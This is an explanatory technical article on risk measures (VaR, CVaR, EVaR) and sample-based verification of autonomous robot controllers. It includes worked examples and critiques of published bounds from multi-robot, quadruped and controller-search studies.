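# Risk-sensitive policy synthesis and verification for autonomous systems in variable environments

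## Policies, environments and measures of risk

Risk-sensitive policy synthesis and verification is an area of control engineering and computer science that deals with autonomous systems, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars, whose results vary from run to run because conditions vary. It provides methods for designing or checking a system's policy, the rule by which it acts, against an explicit measure of risk, such as the average result over the worst tenth of runs.

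Most earlier work followed one of two paradigms that Wang and Chapman (2021) describe in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*. Engineers minimise the expected cost in the risk-neutral paradigm, and the largest cost that disturbances within known bounds could cause in the worst-case paradigm. Worst-case design has worked very well in aerospace, but it needs bounds that engineers can establish and that hold over time, and it can produce behaviour too cautious to be useful. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, illustrate the problems with both paradigms using the example of a car. Few passengers would accept a ride in a car that is only guaranteed not to crash on average, while a car that had to rule out every crash would stay in the garage. A designer can also minimise the expected cost with a larger penalty for crashes, but then the behaviour depends on a hand-tuned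 number with no clear meaning.

### Policies and the two layers of chance

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Engineers who work on continuous motion, such as steering or thrust, usually call it a "controller". The standard model for studying policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the action a direction of travel. Each step adds a cost, measured in time, energy or damage, and the sum over a run is the total cost Z. Z is a random variable because the moves are partly random. The policy determines the probability distribution of Z, and a risk measure reduces that distribution to one number so that engineers can compare policies.

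Chance affects an autonomous system both within an environment and between environments. An environment is one fixed setting of the outside conditions, such as wind strength, floor friction or the layout of obstacles, that lasts for a whole run. A drone that flies the same course twice in wind averaging 5 m/s will meet different gusts each time, even though the environment is the same. On a day when the wind averages 12 m/s, the drone flies in a different environment.

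In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) model a system with two sources of uncertainty. Noise with an unknown distribution disturbs the motion at every instant, while a parameter θ, which influences the controller, stays constant throughout each run. To test the system, they draw a starting state and a value of θ at random, run it once, and give the whole run a single score, which therefore reflects both sources of uncertainty.

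Pooling the randomness within each environment with the variation across environments loses information. Suppose policy A fails in 5% of runs in every environment, while policy B never fails in 95% of environments and always fails in the remaining 5%. Over randomly drawn environments, both fail 5% of the time, so any risk measure that depends only on the pooled distribution of costs gives them the same value. Yet every owner of a robot with policy A sees occasional failures, whereas one in twenty owners of a robot with policy B has a machine that never works. To distinguish the policies, an analyst has to measure risk within each environment first and then examine how it varies across environments.

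Synthesis produces a policy from a model or simulator, a cost, a risk measure and often some constraints, such as a maximum water level for a reservoir. Verification takes an existing policy and produces a statement about it, for example that with 95% confidence no more than 2% of runs will take longer than 40 minutes. Verification does not improve the policy, but it often needs no model, only the ability to run the system and observe it. Many verifiers describe the task through a robustness score, a number for each whole run that is positive when the system met the task and increases with the margin. Negating the score turns it into a cost, where higher is worse.

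### Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and entropic value-at-risk

The most common risk measures in this field describe the upper tail of the cost distribution. Each has a risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes it covers.

The value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

Requiring VaR to stay below a limit is the same as requiring the chance of exceeding that limit to be at most α. Control engineers have long used this requirement, which they call a "chance constraint".

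The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its usual definition is a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / α }

The number s is a trial threshold. The formula adds s and 1/α times the expected overshoot beyond s. For α below 1, this sum is smallest at s = VaR_α(Z). The formula is useful because the sum is convex in s and because a synthesis method can search over s and the policy together without knowing the VaR beforehand.

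The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) comes from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities. For any z > 0, the probability that Z reaches a level a is at most E[exp(zZ)] / exp(za). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for a gives a = (1/z) ln(E[exp(zZ)] / α), and the EVaR is the lowest such level over all z:

EVaR_α(Z) = inf over z > 0 of (1/z) ln( E[exp(zZ)] / α )

The exponential weights large costs heavily, and the EVaR is an upper bound on the CVaR, as the CVaR is on the VaR. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) uses all three in this order. At α = 1, the CVaR and EVaR both equal the mean. As α shrinks to zero, the EVaR approaches the largest possible cost, so adjusting α moves between the risk-neutral and worst-case paradigms. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) recommends this use of α for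 robots. All three measures are static when an analyst applies them once, at the start, to the total cost of a run. In a nested measure, the analyst instead applies the risk measure again at every step to the risk of what follows.

A choice between two routes shows how much the values given by different risk measures can differ. The short route takes 10 minutes with probability 0.95 and 100 minutes with probability 0.05. The long route always takes 20 minutes. With α = 0.1, the values in minutes are as follows.

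| Measure | Short route | Long route | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.5 | 20 | short |
| VaR | 10 | 20 | short |
| CVaR | 55 | 20 | long |
| EVaR | 89.7 | 20 | long |
| Worst case | 100 | 20 | long |

The VaR of the short route is 10 minutes because only 5% of trips take longer, which is within the permitted 10%. The CVaR is 55 minutes, the average of the worst tenth of trips, which consists of the 5% that take 100 minutes and another 5% that take 10. The minimisation formula gives the same result at s = 10, where 10 + (0.05 × 90)/0.1 = 55, and any other s gives a larger value (for example, 60 at s = 20).

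*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes the CVaR as, in general, a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. In the example, the weights are one half each. Authors often describe the CVaR more simply, as the average cost given that the cost is at or above the VaR. Wang and Chapman give a conditional reading of this kind only for a distribution that is continuous at the VaR, and the short route's distribution is not, because many trips take exactly 10 minutes. Averaging all trips of 10 minutes or more gives 14.5, the plain mean, which is too low, and averaging only those longer than 10 minutes gives 100, which is too high.

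The ranking of the routes depends on α as well as on the measure. The short route's CVaR is 10 + 4.5/α minutes when α is at least 0.05, so it has a lower CVaR than the long route only when α is above 0.45. Its VaR is 10 minutes when α is at least 0.05 and jumps to 100 minutes just below that. At α = 0.05, a small error in the estimated chance of a delay can therefore make the calculated VaR wrong by a factor of ten.

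The VaR also stays the same however bad the tail becomes. If the delay lasted 1,000 minutes, the short route's VaR at α = 0.1 would still be 10. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example with two cost distributions. The first gives costs of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second gives costs of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second despite its 0.2 probability of a catastrophic cost.

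### Coherence and the dual form

A risk measure ρ is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** If Z₁ is never higher than Z₂, whatever happens, then ρ(Z₁) ≤ ρ(Z₂).
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain cost c adds exactly c to the risk: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every cost by a number λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so nothing hangs on whether the cost is in minutes or seconds.
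- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks: ρ(Z₁ + Z₂) ≤ ρ(Z₁) + ρ(Z₂).

CVaR and EVaR satisfy all four properties. VaR fails subadditivity, as the short route shows. With independent delays and α = 0.1, one trip has a VaR of 10 minutes. Two trips together have a VaR of 20 minutes, because the chance of at least one delay is 9.75%, just below the permitted 10%. A third trip raises that chance to 14.3% and the VaR of the total to 120 minutes, whereas subadditivity would allow at most 20 + 10 = 30. A fleet manager who adds up the VaRs of individual trips can therefore badly underestimate the VaR of the fleet. Adding up CVaRs avoids this underestimate. The three trips have a joint CVaR of about 127 minutes, and their separate CVaRs add up to 165.

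Other familiar measures fail other conditions. The mean plus the variance is not monotone. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another whose cost in the same four cases is 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more, but its mean plus variance is higher (3.75 against 3.44) because its costs are more spread out. The exponential measure (1/z) ln E[exp(zZ)], with z held fixed, fails positive homogeneity. In an example from Wang and Chapman with z = 1, a cost is 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 otherwise. Doubling the cost gives a risk of 3.81, but twice the original risk is 3.73. The EVaR is the minimum over z of this exponential measure plus ln(1/α)/z. It satisfies positive homogeneity because z can adjust to the scale of the costs.

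Coherence has a second meaning that matters a good deal for systems in variable environments. Under a mild technical condition, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it has the dual form

ρ(Z) = the largest value of E_Q[Z] over all distributions Q in some set 𝒬

A coherent risk is the highest mean cost that an imagined adversary could produce by shifting probability towards bad outcomes, within limits set by the risk measure. For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. On the short route with α = 0.1, this raises the chance of a delay from 5% to 50%, and the mean becomes 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 minutes, the same as before. For EVaR, the relative entropy of the shifted distribution Q, which measures how far Q departs from the original distribution, may be at most ln(1/α). This looser limit lets the chance of a delay rise to about 88.5%, which gives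 a mean of 89.7 minutes.

So a planner that minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 also protects against underestimating the delay's probability by a factor of up to ten. This protection covers only outcomes to which the model gives some probability, because reweighting cannot add new ones. If the model leaves out a three-hour road closure, so does every distribution in 𝒬, whatever the value of α.

### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

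All these definitions assume that the distribution of Z is known, but nobody knows it for a real robot. Engineers usually have a set of test runs instead. The simplest way to get a guarantee from these runs is to take the highest cost observed.

Suppose the N runs are independent, and let M be the largest of their costs. For a violation probability ε, say 0.02, let v be the VaR of Z at risk level ε, which is the smallest value that Z exceeds with probability at most ε. A single run has a cost below v with probability at most 1 − ε. M is below v only if all N costs are, and since the runs are independent, this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Otherwise, M is at least v, and a new run's cost exceeds M with probability at most ε.

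To hold the chance of a misleading test to some small number η, the engineer needs (1 − ε)^N ≤ η. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

N ≥ ln(η) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.02 and η = 0.05 the right-hand side is 148.3, so 149 runs suffice. With 95% confidence, at most 2% of future runs will have a higher cost than the worst of the 149.

This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. "Approximately" refers to ε, the fraction of future runs that may still violate the bound. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − η, which is a property of the test rather than the robot. If many teams each certified a policy this way with fresh runs, at most about one in twenty would, on average, publish a bound that more than 2% of later runs violate. Raising the confidence requires relatively few extra runs, with 342 needed for 99.9% instead of 95%. Reducing the fraction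 of violations requires more, since the number of runs grows roughly as 1/ε, and halving ε to 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 299 runs.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution, the number of states or the complexity of the robot. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames reach the same result through the scenario approach, which solves an uncertain problem on sampled cases and bounds the probability that the solution fails on a new case. Their problem is to find the lowest number that is at least as high as every sampled cost, which is M. The general theorem covers convex problems with d unknowns and replaces (1 − ε)^N with the sum of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) for i from 0 to d − 1, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. With one unknown, this sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. With two, the same ε and η require 236 samples instead of 149.

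They also checked the bound numerically on a uniform, a normal and a chi-type distribution at four values of ε, with 5,000 samples in each of 30 repetitions. In all 360 trials the largest sample was above the true VaR, often far above it. For the standard normal distribution, the smallest gap in any repetition was 0.78 at ε = 0.01 and 0.07 at ε = 0.001. The bound is safe, but it becomes loose when the sample is much larger than the chosen ε requires.

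The guarantee requires that the runs be independent, that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs, and that nobody adjust the policy after seeing the results. To meet the last condition, careful studies keep a verification set, a collection of sampled runs or environments used only to certify the finished policy.

Because there are two layers of chance, what the guarantee covers depends on how the runs are sampled. If each run takes place in a freshly drawn environment, the guarantee covers the pooled chance of both layers, but if all 149 runs take place in one warehouse, it covers only that warehouse. The easiest mistake is to treat fifteen runs in each of ten environments as 150 independent draws from the pooled distribution. Policy B, which always fails in 5% of environments, would pass that test with no failures about 60% of the time, since 0.95^10 is 0.60.

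The bound also does not show how severe the remaining violations are. Suppose the delay on the short route had a probability of 1%. A test of 149 trips would meet no delay 22% of the time, and the engineer would then report a bound of 10 minutes. That bound would be correct, since only 1% of trips exceed it, but it would be of little use to a passenger who is stuck for 100 minutes. A bound on the CVaR or EVaR has to account for costs larger than any in the sample, so the engineer needs more information, such as an upper limit on the cost.

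### Origins

Risk-sensitive control is older than these measures. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected reward of an MDP with its certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker with constant risk sensitivity would accept instead. This leads to the exponential measure, which for a small risk parameter z is roughly the mean cost plus z/2 times the variance. Work on linear systems with Gaussian noise followed within about a year. The exponential measure lasted partly because it is easy to compute. An algorithm can work backwards through time using only the current state, whereas the CVaR of a total cost generally requires some record of the history. For a simulated stormwater system, Wang and Chapman report that the exponential measure took 10 minutes and CVaR took 136 hours on the same 30 cores, with code they had not tuned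 for speed. When future costs are discounted, the best policy under an exponential measure can change over time even if the model does not, because discounting shrinks the effective risk parameter at every step. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, give algorithms whose near-optimal policies vary over an initial stretch of periods and then stay constant.

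Coherent measures of risk came from finance, where Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed the four conditions in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, at a time when VaR was the main tool of banks and their regulators. Heath, in a talk of the same title, objected that VaR can discourage diversification because it is not subadditive. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, then made CVaR practical with a technique that calculates VaR and minimises CVaR at the same time, and Amir Ahmadi-Javid added EVaR about a decade later. Majumdar and Pavone brought the four conditions to robotics in 2017, three years after the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk, and argued that robots should meet the same standard. In Wang and Chapman's survey, the older exponential utility was still the most common risk measure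 in research on autonomous systems, followed by CVaR. Sample-size formulas developed separately in control engineering, where Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, derived explicit minimum numbers of samples that were much smaller than classical results had required.

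## Three robots on a shared floor: bounding tail risk from sampled runs

The highest cost in a set of test runs gives a bound on the VaR, but a bound on the CVaR or EVaR also needs an upper limit on the cost. Akella and colleagues combine the highest sampled cost with such a limit in a study of three small wheeled robots that must drive to their goals without coming too close to each other. They then use this bound to search for a better controller. The bound is correct and can be written more simply than in the paper, but the search needs a correction before anyone can rely on the bound for the controller it finds.

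### The robots and their score

The study uses the simulator of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory whose robots researchers can operate remotely. Each robot moves like a unicycle, with a forward speed and a turning rate. One part of the controller steers the robots towards their goals, and a safety filter changes the commands when two robots risk a collision. The filter relies on a barrier function, a number that depends on the robots' positions and stays positive as long as they are safe. Here it is the smallest distance between any two robots, minus 0.15 m.

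For each run, the simulator places three starting positions and three goals on a 2 m by 1.2 m floor, drawing uniformly from all arrangements in which the starts are at least 0.45 m from each other and the goals are too. The robots then have 30 seconds to reach their goals. Because each run has new starts and goals, the guarantees cover both layers of randomness together. They hold only for this uniform distribution, so a warehouse where all the robots head for one charging point would need a separate test.

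The robustness score is in metres. If the robots stay at least 0.15 m apart and reach their goals, the score is the lowest value of the barrier function during the run, so a run in which the smallest distance between two robots is 0.25 m scores 0.10. If two robots come closer than 0.15 m, the score is minus the shortfall. If the robots keep their distance but do not get within 0.1 m of their goals, the score is minus the distance by which they fall short. The study sets any score below −0.1 to −0.1.

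The printed formula does not quite match this description, which requires all three robots to reach their goals. The formula's goal term is the largest of the three robots' margins, which is positive as soon as one robot arrives. If the simulation uses this formula, it counts some runs as successes even though two robots never reach their goals.

The cost Z is the negative of the score. Because the score is cut off at −0.1, Z never exceeds 0.1, which gives the upper limit ℓ that the bound requires. But the cut-off also assigns the same cost to very different failures, such as a robot stopping 25 cm from its goal and one stopping 2 m away.

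### A bound from the worst run

The study sets the risk level α at 0.1, the violation probability ε at 0.02 and the confidence at 95%, which requires 149 runs. Let x be the highest cost among them. With 95% confidence, at most 2% of all runs cost more than x, and no run costs more than ℓ. If so, the worst possible case is a cost of ℓ in 2% of runs and x in the other 98%. The worst tenth of runs would then consist of two percentage points at ℓ and eight at x, with an average of 0.2ℓ + 0.8x. In general, for ε below α,

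CVaR_α(Z) ≤ x + (ε/α)(ℓ − x)

Akella and colleagues instead present the bound as a nonconvex optimisation problem with two tuning variables, μ and t. The closed form follows from their version in a few steps. For the CVaR, μ and t matter only through their product s = μt, which is the trial threshold in the definition of the CVaR. For a run with cost z, let

L(z, s) = s + max(z − s, 0)/α

The mean of L over all runs, minimised over s, is the CVaR. L never decreases when z increases. Raising every cost up to x to exactly x, and every higher cost to ℓ, can therefore only increase the mean, so

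E[L(Z, s)] ≤ (1 − ε) L(x, s) + ε L(ℓ, s)

As s increases, the right-hand side falls with slope 1 − 1/α until s reaches x. Between x and ℓ its slope is 1 − ε/α, and above ℓ its slope is 1. When ε is below α, the middle slope is positive and the minimum is at s = x, where the right-hand side equals x + (ε/α)(ℓ − x). When ε is above α, the minimum is at s = ℓ and the bound is ℓ, which the engineer knew before the test.

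The study advises choosing ε below one minus the confidence, here 0.05, to keep the bound from collapsing to ℓ. The closed form shows that ε must be below α instead. For example, if α = 0.01, then ε = 0.02 follows the advice, but the bound still collapses to ℓ.

The published proof also has a gap, which the closed form helps to fill. The proof establishes the inequality with 95% confidence for each fixed pair of tuning variables, then takes the pair with the lowest value. That choice depends on the data, so the separate 95% guarantees for each pair do not cover it. The bound still holds because its validity rests on a single event, that at most 2% of runs cost more than x. If that is true, the inequality above holds for every s at once, and the engineer can pick the best one.

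With ℓ = 0.1, the bound is 0.8x + 0.02, so the assumed limit has a fifth of the weight. The bound shows that the average score in the worst tenth of runs is positive only if all 149 sampled runs succeed with a margin of more than 2.5 cm. Even then, up to 2% of future runs may fail.

The cut-off in the score has a large effect on the bound. In an earlier study, Akella and colleagues tested the same kind of robots with a similar score but no cut-off, and in one of 50 repetitions the worst score was −2.26. If a test's worst score is 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, the CVaR bound is −0.14, which means an average score of at least 0.14 in the worst tenth of runs. With ℓ = 2.26, the bound is 0.29, and the same 149 successful runs are no longer enough to show that this average is positive.

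The same substitution works for EVaR, since the exponential also never decreases with cost. It gives the EVaR of a cost that equals ℓ with probability 0.02 and x otherwise. In the dual form, an adversary may raise the 2% until the relative entropy reaches ln 10, at about 73.5%. The EVaR bound is therefore about 0.265x + 0.735ℓ, with nearly three quarters of the weight on the assumed value ℓ. It shows a positive score only if every run keeps a margin of at least about 28 cm. Hardly any controller could achieve this, because the robots may start with a margin of just 30 cm. Akella and colleagues noticed that their EVaR bounds looked looser than their CVaR bounds and suspected that this was because EVaR is more conservative. Much of the difference comes from the weight on ℓ, which is 20% in the CVaR bound and 73.5% in the EVaR bound.

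To check the method, they repeated the 149-run test 50 times and compared the bounds with values estimated from 20,000 runs. For both measures, all 50 bounds were above the estimated value. This is a fairly mild check, since a method that failed 5% of the time would have a 7.7% chance of passing all 50 repetitions.

The earlier study checked the underlying VaR bound in more detail, using 500 runs per test with ε = 0.0275 and 99.9999% confidence. Over 50 repetitions with three robots, the share of runs that scored below the bound never exceeded 1.14%. With six robots and the same number of test runs, it never exceeded 1.46%.

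### Bounds that use every run

More runs do not bring the worst-run bound closer to the true CVaR, because x never falls as runs are added and eventually approaches the highest cost the robots can incur. Bounds that use every run avoid this problem. According to *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024), Brown gave the first such bound for the CVaR in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (2007), and Thomas and Learned-Miller improved on it in *Concentration inequalities for conditional value at risk* (2019).

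The 2019 bound starts from the sampled costs, each with probability 1/N. It moves a share g of the probability from the lowest costs to ℓ and takes the CVaR of the altered distribution. For a confidence of 1 − η, the share is

g = √( ln(1/η) / (2N) )

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality ensures, with this confidence, that the altered distribution is at least as bad as the true one at all cost levels simultaneously, so the guarantee covers the whole tail.

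The assumption ℓ has a weight of g/α in this bound, so the bound is useful only if g is below α. This requires at least ln(1/η)/(2α²) runs. For α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the minimum is 150, one more than the 149 runs in the robots' test. Even with 150 runs, almost all the weight is on ℓ. Reducing that weight to a fifth takes 3,745 runs with this bound, compared with 149 for the worst-run bound.

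The order reverses when failures are common enough to appear in the test. The short route from the previous section takes 10 minutes, or 100 minutes with probability 0.05, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 55 minutes. Suppose it is known that no trip takes longer than 100 minutes. A test of 149 trips will almost certainly include a delay, and the worst-run bound then stays at 100 minutes however many more trips are added. If 5% of the sampled trips have a delay, the bound that uses every trip is 73 minutes after 3,745 trips and 63 minutes after 20,000.

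Vincent and colleagues compared the bounds on a simulated swimming robot and found the 2019 bound less conservative than that of Akella and colleagues. They used 100 runs, a risk level of 0.3 and a confidence of 80%. At those settings, the 2019 bound needs only 9 runs to be useful. At the stricter settings of the three-robot study, it would have been no better than ℓ. The choice of bound should therefore depend on the number of runs and the likely failure rate. The engineer has to choose before the test or divide the permitted 5% error between the two bounds.

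Both bounds need a limit such as ℓ. Vincent and colleagues explain that without one, any claimed bound on the CVaR is violated by some distribution that places a little probability on a high enough cost. Bhat and Prashanth (2019), in *Concentration of risk measures*, bound the error of a CVaR estimate even for costs without an upper limit, but they must make other assumptions about the distribution. An engineer who knows neither an upper limit nor whether such assumptions hold can still bound the VaR.

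### Searching for a better controller

The robots' controller has four adjustable parameters. Three are steering gains between 0.2 and 5. The fourth is a decay constant in the safety filter and ranges from 0.1 to 200. Akella and colleagues draw 459 settings uniformly at random, test each one in 149 runs and keep the setting with the lowest CVaR bound.

The number 459 comes from the same sample-size formula as before, with settings in place of runs. At ε = 0.01, sampling 459 settings gives 99% confidence that the best one sampled is among the best 1% of all settings. The calculation works for any number of parameters and does not require knowing how they affect the robots.

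The winner's CVaR bound was −0.1489. To check its rank, the study drew 20,000 further settings and calculated their bounds, which placed the winner in the top 1%. The winner also had a lower VaR and CVaR at α = 0.1 than the controller that comes with the Robotarium.

The search took 68,391 runs of 30 seconds, or about 570 hours of robot time, which is practical only in a simulator. On real robots it would also have to try many unsafe settings. Akella and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to using the method on hardware, and add that a setting that does well in the simulator may not on real robots.

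A top 1% ranking is relative to the family of controllers searched, so a controller with that rank may still be poor if the family is poor. Suppose only one setting in a thousand keeps the robots safe. A search over 459 settings would then miss all the safe ones with probability 63%. In that case, the best setting found would be unsafe, even though it would very probably still be in the top 1%, as guaranteed.

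The study's demonstration on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, makes the method look stronger than it generally is. With nine cities, a random sample of 299 of the 362,880 routes included one in the top 0.0003%. But with a thousand cities placed at random in a square with sides of length 1, a random route is about 520 long and a route at the edge of the top 1% is still about 500 long, while the shortest is about 23. Beating 99% of the routes means little in this case because almost all of them are similarly bad.

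Rank also depends on how the engineer samples the family's parameters. Sampling the filter's decay constant uniformly between 0.1 and 200 puts 95% of the draws above 10 and fewer than 0.5% below 1, so the search would rarely find good settings if they were below 1. Sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale would put 30% of the draws below 1, and "the top 1%" would then refer to a different population of controllers.

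The search ranks settings by bounds from 149 random runs, and these bounds vary from test to test even for the same controller. A setting can reach the top 1% because it is good or because its runs happened to go well. Even if all the settings were equally good, the search would still pick one with an unusually low bound.

### Confidence after selection

This luck also affects the guarantee for the chosen controller. Before the search, each controller's bound holds with 95% confidence. The engineer no longer has that confidence in the lowest of the 459 bounds, because picking the lowest makes it more likely that the bound is too low.

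Vincent and colleagues prove that if m bounds each have confidence 1 − η and are computed from separate, independent runs, the lowest bound holds with probability at least (1 − η)^m. For 459 bounds at 95% confidence, this minimum is about 6 in 100 billion, which is practically no guarantee. The actual probability can be much higher. If one controller is so much better than the others that it would have the lowest bound with any set of runs, its bound still holds with 95% confidence. But the engineer cannot know this without assumptions about the controllers. The actual probability equals the minimum when all the controllers have the same true risk and each bound fails exactly 5% of the time.

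Suppose, for example, that each of the 459 controllers scores 0.2 in 96% of runs and −0.1 in the other 4%. The true CVaR of the cost is then −0.08. The bound is wrong only if a test of 149 runs has no failures, in which case it is −0.14. For a single controller, the probability of such a test is 0.96^149, or 0.23%, well below the permitted 5%. But the probability that at least one of the 459 controllers has such a test is 65%. The search would pick that controller, and the engineer would report an average score of at least 0.14 in the worst tenth of runs when the true average is 0.08.

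The engineer also chose the tuning variables in the bound after seeing the data, but this did not cause the problem, because all values of s depend on the same 149 runs and the same event. But each controller has its own runs, and any of the 459 tests can go wrong separately.

Vincent and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by simulating a robotic hand that turns over an egg of uncertain density and friction. They tested each of 20 plans in 30 runs and picked the plan with the lowest VaR bound at α = 0.3, allowing each bound an error rate of up to 20%. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan was too low more than 20% of the time. When they corrected for the number of plans, the error rate stayed within 20%.

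For the three robots, the simplest remedy is to test the winner on a verification set of 149 new runs and report only the bound from those runs. This adds 75 minutes of simulated robot time to the 570 hours of the search. But the selection problem returns if the new bound is disappointing and the engineer switches to the runner-up.

Alternatively, the engineer can make every bound strict enough to remain valid after the selection. Dividing the 5% error among 459 controllers leaves about 0.011% for each, which requires 452 runs per controller at ε = 0.02. The slightly less strict correction that Vincent and colleagues use for independent runs requires 451. Either way, the search needs about 207,000 runs instead of 68,391. The bounds then hold for all 459 controllers together, so the engineer can choose any of them for any reason.

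A third option is to keep the original runs and accept a weaker bound. If the published figure of −0.1489 comes from the closed form with ε = 0.02 and ℓ = 0.1, the winner's worst score was about 0.211. With 149 runs and an error of 0.011% per controller, ε rises to about 0.059, which increases the weight on ℓ from 20% to 59%. The corrected bound is about −0.026. The data still support a positive average score in the worst tenth of runs, but the guaranteed margin shrinks from 15 cm to under 3 cm.

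The abstract of Akella and colleagues' journal version, published in November 2024, still describes the policies as "guaranteed to achieve a minimum level of system performance" and mentions no correction for selection. Vincent and colleagues, who cite the journal version, write that choosing the policy with the lowest bound requires such a correction. The claim about minimum performance needs it, but the claim about rank does not, because it concerns the measured bounds.

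### A four-legged robot and 7,500 transitions

The group has also tested real robots. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, try to get more information from each run by treating every time step as a data point. They record the state at fixed intervals and, for each pair of consecutive states, divide the new value of the barrier function by the absolute value of the old one. The smallest ratio in the data is the decay constant γ. If γ is 0.9, the safety margin never shrank by more than 10% in one step. If γ is negative, at least one step ended in an unsafe state.

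Their main hardware example is the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to stay at least 0.35 m away from four stationary obstacles in a 3 m by 3 m square. They made 50 runs with random starts and obstacle positions, each with 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. This gave 7,500 transitions from 12.5 minutes of data, with γ = 0.3931. Using N = 7,500 in the formula, they conclude with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.19% of runs would become unsafe within 150 steps.

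The formula requires independent samples, but these transitions are not independent. Each one begins in the state where the previous one ended, and all 150 in a run share the same obstacles. Akella and Ames support their sampling method with three simple mathematical systems, for which the recorded states have the expected distribution. This shows that the transitions taken together follow the right distribution, but not that they are independent.

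The proof also treats the share of unsafe transitions as equal to the share of runs that contain one, which would be a problem even if the transitions were independent. If one run in 100 has a single unsafe transition among its 150, then 1% of runs are unsafe but only 1 in 15,000 transitions is. The share of unsafe runs can be up to 150 times the share of unsafe transitions, so a limit of 0.19% on unsafe transitions only limits unsafe runs to about 28%.

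A valid analysis can use the 50 runs as the samples, since each has its own random start and obstacles. Fifty safe runs show with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of runs are unsafe. At the 99.9999% confidence that Akella and Ames chose, the limit is 24%. Reaching 0.19% at that confidence would require about 7,300 safe runs, which would take 30 hours instead of 12.5 minutes.

Suppose that 5% of obstacle layouts make the robot come too close. All 50 runs would still be safe with probability 7.7%, and the engineer would then report a limit of 0.19%. The procedure's error rate in this case is 7.7%, not one in a million. This is the same mistake as counting fifteen runs in each of ten environments as 150 independent tests.

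Akella and Ames repeated their procedure in the Robotarium simulator 50 times with three robots and 50 times with four, and the estimated violation probability was always below the limit. But violations were so rare, around 1 in 100,000, that the test could hardly have exposed either problem. An easy repair is to take the smallest ratio in each run as one data point. The value of γ still measures how quickly the margin can shrink, but the number of samples is then the number of runs.

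Akella and Ames tested three real Robotarium robots and found a failure that the simulator had not shown. In the simulator, 100 runs gave γ = 0.953. On the hardware, one of 100 runs became unsafe, and γ was −3.057. This failure is a valuable counterexample to the simulated result. Another 400 hardware runs contained no transition with a ratio below −3.057, which Akella and Ames take as support for their probability limit. However, the limit concerns only transitions worse than the one that failed. A transition with a ratio of −1 also ends in an unsafe state, but this comparison would not count it.

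## A small decision problem where planning for tail risk fails

The search for a better controller on the shared floor treated each setting as a black box. An engineer who has an MDP of the system can instead calculate a policy with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a run. This method is exact for the average cost, but for the CVaR of the total cost, researchers relied for eight years on an extension that can return the wrong policy and a CVaR that is too low. The error can occur even in a problem with a single decision.

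### Why the cost so far matters

To minimise the average cost, dynamic programming gives each state x one number V(x), the lowest expected cost from x to the end of the run:

V(x) = min over actions a of { c(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′) }

Here c(x, a) is the cost of taking action a in state x, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The planner works backward from the final states, one decision at a time. It needs only one number per state because expected costs add. The cost already incurred raises the expected cost of every option by the same amount, so it never changes which option is best.

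It can change which option has the best CVaR. Suppose a robot must cross a drawbridge before it chooses between the short route (10 minutes, or 100 with probability 0.05) and the long route (always 20 minutes). The bridge holds the robot up for 100 minutes with probability 0.05. At α = 0.1, the four possible policies have these CVaRs:

| Route if on time | Route after a delay | CVaR of total time (minutes) |
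|---|---|---|
| long | short | 67.25 |
| long | long | 70 |
| short | short | 105 |
| short | long | 107.75 |

The best policy takes the short route after a bridge delay and a different route when the robot is on time, although the robot stands at the same junction with the same roads ahead. Trips with a bridge delay make up half of the worst tenth whichever route they take, so only their average time matters, and the short route is faster on average. On-time trips make up the other half, and if they took the short route, almost all of that half would be 100-minute trips.

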